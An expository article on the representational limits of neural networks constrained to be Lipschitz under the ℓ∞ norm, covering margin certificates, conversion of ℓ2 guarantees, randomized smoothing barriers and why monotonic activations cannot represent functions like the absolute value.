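# Representational limits of networks that are Lipschitz with respect to the ℓ∞ norm

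## Lipschitz networks and the guarantees they give under the ℓ∞ norm

A neural network that classifies images takes the colour values of the pixels as input and computes one score for each class. It predicts the class with the largest score. In a Lipschitz network, the designer limits in advance how fast the scores can change as the input changes. Anyone who knows this limit can prove, for a given image, that no alteration below a certain size changes the prediction. The proof requires one run of the network (a forward pass), a subtraction and a division.

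Such proofs are of interest because of adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered slightly, often invisibly, so that the network gets them wrong. Testing a network against attacks gives limited reassurance. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes a recurring pattern in which a defence withstood the attacks known when it appeared, then failed against stronger or merely better-tuned ones. A proof also covers attacks that nobody has tried.

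### Perturbations and the ℓ∞ ball

Any such proof requires a measure of how large an alteration is. The alteration, or perturbation, is a vector δ that the attacker adds to the input x. The ℓ∞ norm of δ is its largest absolute coordinate, ‖δ‖∞ = max |δ_i|. The more familiar ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared coordinates. For δ = (0.03, −0.01, 0.02), the ℓ∞ norm is 0.03 and the ℓ2 norm is about 0.037.

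The ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around x is a cube centred on x, containing every input that differs from x by at most ε in each coordinate. Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which is commonly divided by 255 before being fed to a network. A radius of ε = 8/255, about 0.031, therefore lets an attacker change every value in the image at once by up to 8 levels in either direction. In CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so the attacker can change 3,072 values. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness*, call the radii 2/255 and 8/255 common practice on this benchmark. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the usual radii are 0.1 and 0.3.

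### The margin certificate

A function f is L-Lipschitz under the ℓ∞ norm if, for every pair of inputs x and x′,

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖∞ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖∞.

If a network is L-Lipschitz with the ℓ∞ norm on both its inputs and outputs, no output can change by more than L times the largest change in any input coordinate. The average of two numbers is 1-Lipschitz in this sense. Their sum is 2-Lipschitz but not 1-Lipschitz, because raising both numbers by 0.1 raises the sum by 0.2.

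Now take a classifier whose scores form an L-Lipschitz function. Let y be the predicted class and j any other class. The margin is the gap between the largest score and the second largest, so f_y(x) − f_j(x) is at least the margin. A perturbation δ can lower f_y by at most L‖δ‖∞ and can raise f_j by at most L‖δ‖∞. The gap between them after the perturbation is therefore at least

margin − 2L‖δ‖∞,

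which stays positive as long as ‖δ‖∞ < margin/(2L). Below that radius no rival can overtake y, and the prediction stands.

Suppose a 1-Lipschitz network gives an image the scores 0.52 for "cat", 0.42 for "dog" and less for everything else. The margin is 0.10 and the certified radius is 0.05, or a little under 13 of the 255 pixel levels. The prediction "cat" is therefore certified at ε = 8/255, which requires only a margin above 16/255 (about 0.063). With the same scores and L = 10, the radius would fall to 0.005, just over one level. Multiplying all the scores by ten leaves the radius unchanged, because it multiplies both the margin and L by ten. Researchers therefore mostly fix L = 1 and study how large a margin the network can reach.

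A large margin alone is very little evidence of robustness. Brau and colleagues plotted the margin around one CIFAR-10 image for an ordinary ResNet-56 and a 1-Lipschitz network. The ResNet-56 had a margin of 10.2 at the image, but this fell to zero within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07. The 1-Lipschitz network had a certified ℓ2 radius of about 0.24.

The factor 2 in the denominator is specific to the ℓ∞ norm. Under the ℓ2 norm the factor is √2, because the Lipschitz condition limits the combined change in the two scores, so they cannot both change by the maximum amount at once. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues also point out that the Lipschitz constant alone cannot give a better certificate, because for some L-Lipschitz functions the winning score falls and the runner-up rises by exactly the amounts in the derivation.

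### Certified radius, true radius and certified accuracy

For a correctly classified input, the true robust radius is the distance to the nearest input that the network puts in a different class. *Towards Certifying ℓ∞ Robustness using Neural Networks with ℓ∞-dist Neurons* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2021) cites a proof that computing this radius exactly is NP-hard for ReLU networks, which makes it impractical for large ones. The certified radius is a lower bound on the true radius and can be much smaller.

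For example, a classifier with a single input x might predict class A when x is positive and class B when x is negative. At x = 0.4, its true robust radius is 0.4, regardless of the scores used to make the predictions. If the scores are f_A = x and f_B = 0, the margin is 0.4 and the certificate gives only 0.2, because it accounts for a possible increase in f_B even though f_B is constant. If the scores are f_A = x and f_B = −x, the margin is 0.8 and the certificate gives the full 0.4. Both pairs of scores are 1-Lipschitz and give identical predictions, so the size of the guarantee depends on which scores the network computes, and hence on which scores its architecture can compute.

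A certificate also guarantees only that a prediction is stable, so, as Brau and colleagues stress, a confident but wrong prediction can have a valid certificate. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, which is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and whose certified radius is at least a stated ε. Suppose a network classifies 70 of 100 test images correctly, and 45 of those 70 have a certified radius above 8/255. Its certified accuracy at 8/255 is 45%. If the best known attack at that radius defeats 15 of the 70, at most 55 are robust, so the network's true robust accuracy is between 45% and 55%.

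### Building a network whose constant is at most 1

Every ordinary feed-forward network, built from weighted sums and the usual activations, has a finite Lipschitz constant, but computing it exactly is NP-hard. The bounds that one can compute are often too high to give meaningful certificates, according to *Pay attention to your loss* (2021). The fastest bound to compute is the product of the layers' constants. For ten layers with a constant of 2 each, this bound is 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and a margin of 10 then certifies a radius of about 0.005. Designers therefore constrain the Lipschitz constant of each layer from the start.

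An affine layer maps x to Wx + b, where W is a matrix of weights and b is a vector of biases. If the input changes by δ, the biases cancel and output i changes by Σ_j w_ij δ_j, whose absolute value is at most (Σ_j |w_ij|) · ‖δ‖∞. The attacker can reach this bound by moving every coordinate by ‖δ‖∞ in the direction of its weight's sign. The layer's Lipschitz constant under the ℓ∞ norm is therefore the largest absolute row sum of W, the matrix ∞-norm ‖W‖∞. The layer is 1-Lipschitz if and only if the absolute weights in each row sum to at most 1.

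The matrix with rows (0.5, −0.5) and (0.3, 0.6) has absolute row sums of 1.0 and 0.9, so the layer is 1-Lipschitz under the ℓ∞ norm. The worst perturbation of size 0.1 for its first output is (0.1, −0.1), which moves that output by 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.1 and the other by −0.03. The matrix with rows (0.8, −0.6) and (0.6, 0.8) is a rotation, so it preserves Euclidean length and is 1-Lipschitz under the ℓ2 norm. It is not 1-Lipschitz under the ℓ∞ norm, because its absolute row sums are 1.4, and the same perturbation moves its first output by 0.14. Most work on Lipschitz networks has gone into the ℓ2 case, where the relevant quantity is the largest singular value of W. This value is usually estimated by iteration, which row sums don't need. Brau and colleagues warn that the standard iteration approaches the value from below, so stopping early understates L and inflates every certified radius.

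A standard activation σ acts on each coordinate separately, so if σ is 1-Lipschitz as a function of one number, it cannot increase the change in any coordinate. A smooth σ is 1-Lipschitz if its slope never exceeds 1 in absolute value. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, list the Lipschitz constants of common activations: 1 for ReLU (which replaces negative values by 0) and for tanh, 1/4 for the sigmoid, and about 1.13 for GELU, which a designer would have to scale down slightly to make it 1-Lipschitz. The absolute value also has constant 1. Unlike ReLU, it is not monotonic, which will matter later.

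Chaining the parts together preserves the limit. If g is L_g-Lipschitz and f is L_f-Lipschitz, then

‖g(f(x)) − g(f(x′))‖∞ ≤ L_g ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖∞ ≤ L_g L_f ‖x − x′‖∞.

The Lipschitz constant of a network is at most the product of its layers' constants, so a network whose layers each have constant 1 has constant at most 1 at any depth. The network's constant can be smaller than this product. For example, if one layer copies a number x into the pair (x, x) and the next takes half the difference of the pair, each layer has constant 1 under the ℓ∞ norm, but their composition always outputs 0 and so has constant 0.

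Zhang, Jiang and colleagues put these parts together in the definition of a standard Lipschitz network, the main object of study in what follows. It has M layers, takes x⁽⁰⁾ = x as its input and computes

x⁽ˡ⁾ = σ⁽ˡ⁾(W⁽ˡ⁾ x⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ + b⁽ˡ⁾), with ‖W⁽ˡ⁾‖∞ ≤ 1 and σ⁽ˡ⁾ 1-Lipschitz, for l = 1, …, M.

The last activation is usually the identity, so the final layer outputs weighted sums. Convolutional layers fit the definition because they are affine layers with many shared or zero weights. The activations may differ from layer to layer and need not be monotonic, but each must act on one coordinate at a time. This excludes any operation that compares coordinates, such as sorting them.

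### Being 1-Lipschitz and being representable

Every standard Lipschitz network computes a 1-Lipschitz function, but even large networks of this kind cannot compute or closely approximate some 1-Lipschitz functions, including ones as simple as the logical OR. Classical theorems show that ordinary networks can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region. These theorems don't carry over to standard Lipschitz networks because their constructions violate the limits on the weights, as Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2019) observe in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*.

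The larger of two numbers, max(x₁, x₂), makes the difference concrete. This function is 1-Lipschitz under the ℓ∞ norm: if neither number moves by more than ε, neither does the larger one. For inputs between 0 and 1, an ordinary ReLU network computes it exactly by way of the identity

max(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂).

The hidden layer of this network has the rows (1, −1) and (0, 1), and the output layer has the row (1, 1). The largest absolute row sum is 2 in both layers, so the layer-by-layer bound is 4, although the function's true Lipschitz constant is 1. Halving all the weights makes this a standard Lipschitz network, but its output is then only a quarter of the maximum. A classifier that takes its margin from that output loses three quarters of the margin. This calculation shows only that one construction fails. Proving that every construction fails, whatever the width, depth or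 activation, requires a different kind of argument.

Much of that argument uses Boolean inputs, which are vectors whose coordinates are all 0 or 1. A Boolean function maps a vector of d such coordinates to 0 or 1, and it is symmetric if its value depends only on how many coordinates are 1. OR (at least one), AND (all of them), majority (at least half) and parity (an odd number) are all symmetric. Boolean inputs suit the ℓ∞ norm because any two distinct inputs are exactly 1 apart, however many coordinates differ.

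The continuous counterparts are the order statistics. The k-th order statistic x_(k) is the k-th largest coordinate of x, so for x = (0.2, 0.9, 0.5) we have x_(1) = 0.9, x_(2) = 0.5 and x_(3) = 0.2. Each is 1-Lipschitz under the ℓ∞ norm, for the same reason as the maximum. On zeros and ones, x_(k) equals 1 exactly when at least k of the inputs equal 1, so x_(1) is the OR function and x_(d) is the AND function.

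## Converting an ℓ2 guarantee into an ℓ∞ guarantee

Because most work on Lipschitz networks has gone into the ℓ2 case, an obvious shortcut is to train a good ℓ2 network and translate its certificates. The translation takes one line. No coordinate of δ exceeds ‖δ‖∞ in absolute value, so for an input with d coordinates

‖δ‖2² = δ_1² + … + δ_d² ≤ d · ‖δ‖∞², and hence ‖δ‖2 ≤ √d · ‖δ‖∞.

A certificate that covers every perturbation of Euclidean length below r therefore also covers every perturbation with an ℓ∞ norm below r/√d.

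The ℓ2 certificate covers a ball of radius r around the input, and the converted certificate covers the largest axis-aligned cube that is centred on the input and fits inside the ball. The cube's corners touch the surface of the ball, and the centre of each face is r/√d from the input. The cube fills 64% of the ball in two dimensions, 37% in three and 0.4% in ten. The ℓ2 certificate alone does not justify a larger cube, because the corners would lie outside the ball.

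### The radii that the benchmarks require

For CIFAR-10, d = 3,072 and √d is about 55.4. Certifying ε = 8/255 by conversion requires an ℓ2 radius of about 1.74, or 443/255, and certifying ε = 2/255 requires about 0.435, or 111/255. An MNIST image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, so √d is 28, and the usual ℓ∞ radii of 0.1 and 0.3 require ℓ2 radii of 2.8 and 8.4.

An ℓ2 radius of 8.4 is too large to certify correctly for some handwritten digits. A perturbation of that length can turn 70 pixels from black to white, and 60 are enough to draw a bar 20 pixels wide and 3 thick across the top of a 1, which makes it a 7. A classifier with ℓ2 certificates at this radius for all its digits would have to give some 1s and 7s the same label. The conversion therefore requires robustness to changes that should alter the prediction, even though an attacker who can change each pixel by only 0.3 cannot draw the bar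 in full white. The problem is milder on CIFAR-10, where a radius of 1.74 allows only a single pixel to go from black to white.

### What current ℓ2 networks give after conversion

In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) compared their ℓ2 network with eight earlier designs at the three standard radii. All the certificates are deterministic, so they involve no random sampling. The LipNeXt network consists largely of orthogonal matrices, which preserve Euclidean length, and its largest version for CIFAR-10 has 512 million parameters. Hu and colleagues also trained some networks on extra images generated by a diffusion model. The best certified accuracies in their comparison are listed below, with the radii converted to ℓ∞.

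| ℓ2 radius | Converted ℓ∞ radius | Best without generated images | Best with generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36/255 | 0.65/255 | 73.2% | 81.7% |
| 72/255 | 1.30/255 | 59.2% | 68.6% |
| 108/255 | 1.95/255 | 49.0% | 55.8% |

Every entry is from LipNeXt except the 49.0%, which is from AOL, a 2022 design that is less accurate on unaltered images but loses accuracy more slowly as the radius grows. Training on generated data raises the accuracy of the same 256-million-parameter LipNeXt from 43.3% to 54.9% at the largest radius.

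The largest ℓ2 radius in the table is just short of the one needed for ε = 2/255, so conversion gives at most 55.8% certified accuracy. One ordinary network trained and certified directly for that ℓ∞ radius reaches 62.7%. For ε = 8/255, the required ℓ2 radius is 443/255, more than four times the largest in the table. AOL's certified accuracy falls by about 7.5 points for every additional 36/255, and at that rate it would reach zero near 343/255. This linear extrapolation is crude over such a distance, and a network trained for the larger radius would do better, but these figures give no reason to expect a competitive result.

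The converted radius shrinks as images get larger. On ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, LipNeXt has a certified accuracy of 22.4% at an ℓ2 radius of 1. For 224 × 224 colour images, √d is about 388, so the converted radius is about two thirds of one colour level.

Brau and colleagues caution that LipNeXt trains in reduced numerical precision, so whether its Lipschitz constant really is 1 depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline. The same uncertainty applies to the converted certificates.

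### When the loss is real

Dividing an ℓ2 radius by √d always gives a valid ℓ∞ radius, but depending on the function, that radius may be much smaller than necessary. Suppose a two-class classifier compares a score f(x) with a threshold t. If f is L-Lipschitz, no perturbation with norm smaller than |f(x) − t|/L changes the prediction.

Let f(x) = (x_1 + … + x_d)/√d. This score has Lipschitz constant 1 under the ℓ2 norm. Raising every coordinate by s raises the score by d·s/√d = √d·s, so its Lipschitz constant under the ℓ∞ norm is √d. If the score is 0.4 above the threshold, the true ℓ2 radius is 0.4 and the true ℓ∞ radius is 0.4/√d. Dividing the ℓ2 radius by √d therefore gives the exact ℓ∞ radius, and no analysis can certify a larger one for this classifier. On CIFAR-10, darkening a whole image by one colour level, which no viewer would notice, lowers this score by 0.22.

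Let f(x) = max x_i, with a threshold of 0.5, and take an input with one coordinate at 0.9 and the rest at 0. To change the prediction, an attacker must lower the largest coordinate by 0.4. This perturbation has size 0.4 under both norms, so the true ℓ2 and ℓ∞ radii are equal. With d = 3,072, converting the ℓ2 radius gives a certified ℓ∞ radius of only 0.0072. The factor of 55 between this and the true radius comes entirely from the certificate.

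Real networks fall between these two cases, and the gradient of the score shows where. Close to an input, the fastest change in the score per unit of ℓ2 distance is the Euclidean length of the gradient, and the fastest change per unit of ℓ∞ distance is the sum of the absolute partial derivatives. The ratio of the second to the first is 1 if only one coordinate matters, as with the maximum, and √d if all coordinates matter equally, as with the sum. For a gradient in a random direction in 3,072 dimensions, the ratio is about 44, out of a maximum of about 55. Training under the ℓ2 norm does not favor gradients concentrated on a few pixels, so we should expect much of the loss from the conversion to be real.

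Attacks give some direct evidence of how much the conversion loses. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, attacked their ℓ2 network, BRONet, with ℓ∞ perturbations. BRONet classifies 81.6% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly and has a certified accuracy of 42.5% at an ℓ2 radius of 108/255, so conversion proves no more than 42.5% at ε = 2/255. Under ℓ∞ attack at ε = 2/255, it still classifies 68.8% correctly. Some of this 26-point gap may come from attacks that missed and some from looseness in the ℓ2 certificate, but the conversion could still account for much of it. The directly certified network with 62.7% certified accuracy keeps 65.9% under attack, a gap of about 3 points.

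At 8/255 the result reverses. BRONet's accuracy under attack is 21.0%, which is an upper bound on its true robust accuracy. Networks trained with interval bounds for this radius have a *certified* accuracy of 35.3% in the same comparison. Even a perfect certificate would not close that gap, because the ℓ2 network itself is not robust enough.

### Converting once or layer by layer

The conversion above happens a single time, at the input. For a network that is 1-Lipschitz under the ℓ2 norm,

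‖f(x) − f(x′)‖∞ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖2 ≤ ‖x − x′‖2 ≤ √d · ‖x − x′‖∞,

so its ℓ∞ constant is at most √d at any depth. It pays to convert the radius and not the constant. Putting L = √d into the ℓ∞ margin certificate gives margin/(2√d), while computing the ℓ2 radius first and then dividing by √d gives margin/(√2·√d), which is 41% larger.

Bounding each layer under the ℓ∞ norm and multiplying the bounds is much worse. A row of n weights with Euclidean length 1 can have absolute weights summing to √n, and a network pays for this at every layer. The maximum of two numbers shows how the waste builds up. Rotate the pair by 45 degrees:

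u = (x_1 + x_2)/√2, v = (x_1 − x_2)/√2, and then max(x_1, x_2) = (u + |v|)/√2.

Both affine steps are 1-Lipschitz under the ℓ2 norm, but each has absolute row sums of √2, so the layer-by-layer bound for one pairwise maximum is 2 under the ℓ∞ norm. Hu and colleagues use the same identity to show that absolute values and rotations can reproduce an activation that outputs the smaller and the larger of each pair.

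A knockout tournament of such pairs finds the largest of 1,024 numbers in ten rounds. The true ℓ∞ constant of this network is 1. The layer-by-layer bound is 2¹⁰ = 1,024, while converting once at the input gives √1,024 = 32. The layer-by-layer bound can be much looser for a real network. An orthogonal matrix of width 2,048, as in one LipNeXt configuration, typically has absolute row sums around 36, and 32 layers of such matrices give a bound with about 50 digits.

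A standard Lipschitz network avoids the product by forcing every row sum below 1 from the start, but this restriction can reduce the certified radius more than conversion does. On inputs of zeros and ones, the maximum is the OR function. The tournament network, with a threshold of 1/2, has an ℓ2 radius of 1/2 on every such input, which converts to an ℓ∞ radius of 1/(2√d), or 2.3/255 when d = 3,072. Zhang and colleagues prove that no standard Lipschitz network can certify a radius above 1/(2d) on every input in a dataset labelled by OR. That bound is 0.04/255 for the same d.

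### Randomized smoothing as a source of ℓ2 certificates

Lipschitz networks are not the only source of ℓ2 guarantees to convert. Randomized smoothing starts from an arbitrary classifier, called the base classifier, and adds random noise to the input many times over. The smoothed classifier predicts the class that wins the most votes. With independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ on every coordinate, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that the prediction is constant within an ℓ2 radius of

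(σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where p_A and p_B are the vote shares of the winner and the runner-up and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With two classes this is σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A). Brau and colleagues point out that smoothing is itself a Lipschitz construction: the function Φ⁻¹ of a vote share is 1/σ-Lipschitz under the ℓ2 norm, whatever the base classifier. The price is that one has to estimate the vote shares by sampling, often with around 100,000 noisy copies per image, and that the guarantee holds only with high probability.

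Gaussian smoothing certificates do well at small radii after conversion to ℓ∞. In *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with σ = 0.12 and divided its ℓ2 radii by √d. Its certified accuracy at 2/255 was 62.6%, compared with 54.0% for the best method without smoothing in their comparison. The 62.6% is close to the 62.7% in the 2025 comparison by Lai, Huang and colleagues, and well above what deterministic ℓ2 networks give after conversion. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) still describes converted Gaussian smoothing as a route to state-of-the-art ℓ∞ certificates.

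Certifying a radius of 8/255 by conversion, with 99% of the votes for one class and 1% for another, requires a σ of about 0.75 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. Noise that large obscures most of the image. At σ = 0.12, certifying even a radius of 2/255 requires one class to receive about 99.985% of the votes.

### Why other noise does not help

Cohen and colleagues suspected that other noise distributions might suit other norms as naturally as Gaussian noise suits ℓ2. For the ℓ∞ norm, results from 2020 and 2021 showed that no choice of noise can remove the factor of √d.

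*Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar et al., 2020) gives the shortest argument. It assumes that the noise in each coordinate is drawn independently from the same symmetric distribution. A smoothing certificate uses only the vote shares, so it must hold for every base classifier that could have produced them. One such classifier depends only on the sum of the coordinates and predicts class A when the noise raises that sum by at most some amount t. For two classes, the argument then goes as follows.

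1. The noise in the sum has standard deviation σ√d, because independent errors partly cancel.
2. If class A wins a share p of the votes, Chebyshev's inequality and the symmetry of the noise give t ≤ σ√d/√(2(1 − p)).
3. An attacker who raises every coordinate by ε raises the sum by dε, with no cancellation. Once dε reaches t, class A has at most half the votes.
4. No valid certificate can therefore exceed t/d, which is at most σ/√(2d(1 − p)).

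This is another form of the sum function above. At p = 0.99, the upper bound is 7.1σ/√d, and Gaussian smoothing, with its ℓ2 guarantee converted to ℓ∞, already gives 2.3σ/√d. A better noise distribution could therefore improve the guarantee by at most a factor of about 3, regardless of image size.

Blum and colleagues drop both independence and symmetry. They consider any noise distribution that guarantees an ℓ∞ radius ε for every base classifier whenever the gap between the top two vote shares exceeds δ. Such noise must look almost the same after any shift of size ε, since otherwise some base classifier could tell the shifted noise from the original and change its votes. Along the direction of a shift, the noise must therefore spread out in proportion to the shift's Euclidean length. At least d/2 mutually perpendicular shifts fit in the cube, each of which moves at least half of the coordinates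 by ε, up or down, and leaves any others unchanged. Each has a Euclidean length of at least ε√(d/2). Adding up the required spread by Pythagoras' theorem gives an average variance per coordinate of at least

ε²d(1 − δ)/(800δ²).

They conclude that dividing a Gaussian ℓ2 radius by √d is almost optimal for smoothing under the ℓ∞ norm.

The result describes growth with d and gives only a weak bound for any particular benchmark. For CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255 and δ = 0.5, the formula requires a noise standard deviation of only 0.087, while Gaussian noise needs 2.6 in the two-class case. Blum and colleagues did not try to optimise the constant, so the theorem does not rule out that some other noise could do much better for images of this size.

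One of their experiments gives some reason to doubt that the noise must eventually drown the image. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 48 and 64 pixels a side, raised σ in proportion from 0.12 to 0.18 and 0.24, and found similar curves of certified accuracy at all three sizes. They take this as support for the predicted relation between ε and σ/√d. But it also means that more noise was tolerable in the larger images, presumably because enlargement adds pixels without adding content. Because the theorem depends on the number of pixels, it may overstate the difficulty for natural images at high resolution.

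In *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, Yang and colleagues (2020) asked which noise is best for a given set of allowed perturbations. They found that the best noise has level sets with the shape of a Wulff crystal, a body from the theory of crystal growth. They proved this only for inputs where the vote is close to even. Zhang and colleagues list this work among those that establish the d^(−1/2) limit for ℓ∞ radii.

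*Completing the Picture* (Wu, Bojchevski and colleagues, 2021) extended the barrier to the ℓ2 norm for continuous noise that is symmetric about the origin. As *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) restates the result, the ℓ2 radius is below 5R/√d, where R is the radius of a ball that contains roughly the winning class's share of the noise. This is consistent with the Gaussian certificate, whose ℓ2 radius does not depend on d. For Gaussian noise, R is close to σ√d, so √d cancels and the bound is about 5σ. The bound shrinks only if the total length of the noise stays fixed while the number of coordinates grows.

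### Ways round the barrier

The proofs all rely on a certificate that uses only the base classifier's votes under one noise distribution, so using more information can give a larger radius. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* also uses votes under a second noise distribution, which rules out some of the worst-case base classifiers. Under assumptions it calls mild, it proves an ℓ2 radius of order √d. Dividing this radius by √d gives an ℓ∞ radius that no longer shrinks with dimension. A 2023 literature review, *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability*, considered this the only work so far to offer both proofs and a possible solution. How much the method helps in practice depends on whether trained classifiers satisfy the assumptions.

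Another kind of extra information is the base classifier's Lipschitz constant. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) combined smoothing with a Lipschitz network on CIFAR-10 and found that certified accuracy moved closer to accuracy under ℓ2 attack, though it presents the figures as approximations, not exact guarantees. Blum and colleagues suggested reducing the dimension before smoothing, for instance with principal component analysis, which keeps only the directions in which the data varies most. The attacker still perturbs the full image, however, so the reduction helps only if the gain from the lower dimension outweighs any amplification of the ℓ∞ perturbation.

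The barrier does not apply to a network whose layers are constrained in the ℓ∞ norm, because its certificate comes from its weights rather than from a vote. Such a network is limited instead by the functions its layers can compute.

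## The absolute value: what monotonic activations cannot represent

The first function that researchers proved to be out of reach for such networks is the absolute value of a single number. An ordinary ReLU network computes it with two hidden units:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

The hidden layer's rows, (1) and (−1), satisfy the limit of 1 on absolute row sums, but the output row, (1, 1), sums to 2. Halving the output row gives a standard Lipschitz network, which computes |x|/2 instead of |x|, even though |x| is itself 1-Lipschitz.

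The lost slope reduces the certified radius. Suppose the inputs −1 and 1 belong to class A and the input 0 belongs to class B. The scores |x| − 1/2 for A and 1/2 − |x| for B have a margin of 1 at all three inputs, so they certify a radius of 1/2. No classifier can do better, because the classes are only 1 apart. If the network can produce only |x|/2, the best scores of this form are |x|/2 − 1/4 and 1/4 − |x|/2, which reduce the margin to 1/2 and the radius to 1/4.

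### A limit on how much the slope can vary

Huster, Chiang and Chadha proved in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (2018) that no ReLU network avoids this loss. They considered networks in which the product of the weight matrices' ∞-norms is at most k, and tracked the slope of each unit's output as the input moves along a straight line.

Their measure, intrinsic variability, is the total variation of the slope plus the slope's absolute value at each end of the line. This is the distance the slope travels if it starts at 0, runs through all its values in order and returns to 0. For both x and ReLU, the slope goes from 0 to 1 and back, a distance of 2. For |x|, it goes from 0 to −1, then to 1, then back to 0, a distance of 4.

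The theorem bounds the output's intrinsic variability by 2k along any line, if the input moves at unit speed in the ℓ∞ norm. At that speed, each input coordinate has a constant slope between −1 and 1, so its variability is at most 2. By the triangle inequality, the variability of a weighted sum is at most the sum of the absolute weights times the largest variability among its inputs.

ReLU does not increase the total change in slope when its input dips below zero and returns. It sets the slope to 0 wherever the input is negative. If the input drops below zero with slope −a and comes back up with slope b, its slope must change by a total of at least a + b in between. The slope of the output goes from −a to 0 to b, a total change of exactly a + b.

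A standard Lipschitz network has k = 1, so with ReLU activations its variability is at most 2, whatever its width or depth. Computing |x| requires k of at least 2, and the two-unit network above has k = 2. A zigzag of n straight pieces with slopes alternating between 1 and −1 has a variability of 2n, so a ReLU network needs k of at least n to compute it. With k = 1, the slopes of the same zigzag can be at most 1/n in magnitude.

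Part of the problem is that multiplying the layers' norms ignores the fact that the two hidden units for |x| are never active at the same time. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang proposed a bound that treats the two layers of a small network together and takes the largest value over all patterns of active and inactive units. For the |x| network, it gives the correct constant, 1. The bound can still be loose because it includes patterns that never occur. For example, the function ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(−x − 1) is 1-Lipschitz and its two units are never active together, but the bound is 2.

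On MNIST, Huster and colleagues obtained better certificates with the joint bound than with the product of norms. Along one line through the input space, the network trained with the joint bound had an intrinsic variability above 2k, so no ReLU network with a norm product of k could represent its function. They take this as a sign that the gain came from greater expressive power.

Their other MNIST results also suggest underfitting. They trained a network with 500 hidden units and penalised the product of its norms. Raising the penalty reduced accuracy on unaltered images and eventually stopped enlarging the certified region, on both training and test images.

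The classes in MNIST and CIFAR-10 are far enough apart to allow much larger certified radii. In their measurements, 95% of MNIST examples are at least 0.98 from the nearest example of another class in ℓ∞ distance, and 95% of CIFAR-10 examples are at least 0.392 away. Some Lipschitz function therefore certifies those examples at radii of 0.49 and 0.196 (50/255), respectively. The function in their proof relies on distances to stored examples and would probably generalise poorly, so these figures show only that class separation is not the obstacle.

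### The same limit for every monotonic activation

The variability argument depends on ReLU, but for |x| a shorter argument covers every monotonic 1-Lipschitz activation. We again move the input along a line at unit ℓ∞ speed. For each unit, we take the smallest interval that contains 0 and all the slopes of its output.

- An input coordinate has one constant slope between −1 and 1, so its interval has length at most 1.
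- A weighted sum whose absolute weights total at most 1 has an interval no longer than the longest among its inputs.
- An increasing activation multiplies each slope by a number between 0 and 1, which keeps it inside the interval. A decreasing activation does the same after a reflection.

The output's interval therefore also has length at most 1. The slopes of |x| are −1 and 1, so any interval containing both has length at least 2.

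This also limits approximation. For such a network f with one input, f(1) − f(0) is at most the top of the interval, and f(−1) − f(0) is at most the distance from 0 to the bottom. Together,

f(1) + f(−1) − 2f(0) ≤ 1,

whereas |x| gives 2. At one of the three points −1, 0 and 1, f must therefore differ from |x| by at least 1/4. The function |x|/2 + 1/4 has exactly this error on the whole interval from −1 to 1, so it is the best possible approximation. Applying the inequality to the two scores in the classification example shows that 1/4 is also the largest radius that a monotonic network can certify at all three inputs.

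Other monotonic activations can produce steeper zigzags than ReLU can. Half the difference of two staircase functions, one rising where the other is flat, is a zigzag with slopes of ±1/2 however many pieces it has, and no monotonic activation can produce a steeper one.

### Gradient attenuation

Anil and colleagues proved a more general result for the ℓ2 norm. It applies to networks with a single output, weight matrices whose largest singular value is at most 1, and monotonic 1-Lipschitz activations applied to each coordinate separately. If the gradient of such a network has Euclidean length 1 at almost every input, the network computes a linear function plus a constant.

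The proof follows the gradient backwards from the output, as backpropagation does. We can assume the activations are increasing, because changing the sign of the weights covers the decreasing case.

1. The gradient of the output with respect to the last hidden layer is the output row of weights, v. Its length is at most 1.
2. Passing back through the activation multiplies each v_i by the activation's slope d_i at that unit, which is between 0 and 1. The squared length falls by Σ_i (1 − d_i²) v_i².
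3. Passing back through a weight matrix cannot increase the length, so the earlier layers cannot make up the loss.
4. If the gradient still has length 1 at the input, there was no loss, and d_i = 1 for every unit with a nonzero weight v_i. Because v is the same for all inputs, this holds for the same units at almost every input.
5. These units only add a constant to what they receive. The last hidden layer therefore merges with the output layer into one affine layer, and the argument repeats until a single affine map is left.

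The shrinking in step 2 is called gradient attenuation. With ReLU, a unit passes the gradient back unchanged when its input is positive and blocks it when its input is negative. Each bend in the network's function therefore reduces its slope somewhere. The gradient of |x| has length 1 everywhere except at 0, and |x| is not linear, so by the theorem these networks cannot represent it.

Zhang and colleagues say that the theorem extends to the ℓ∞ norm with some effort. For this norm, the size of the gradient is the sum of the absolute partial derivatives, and the loss in step 2 becomes Σ_i (1 − d_i)|v_i|, which is zero under the same condition.

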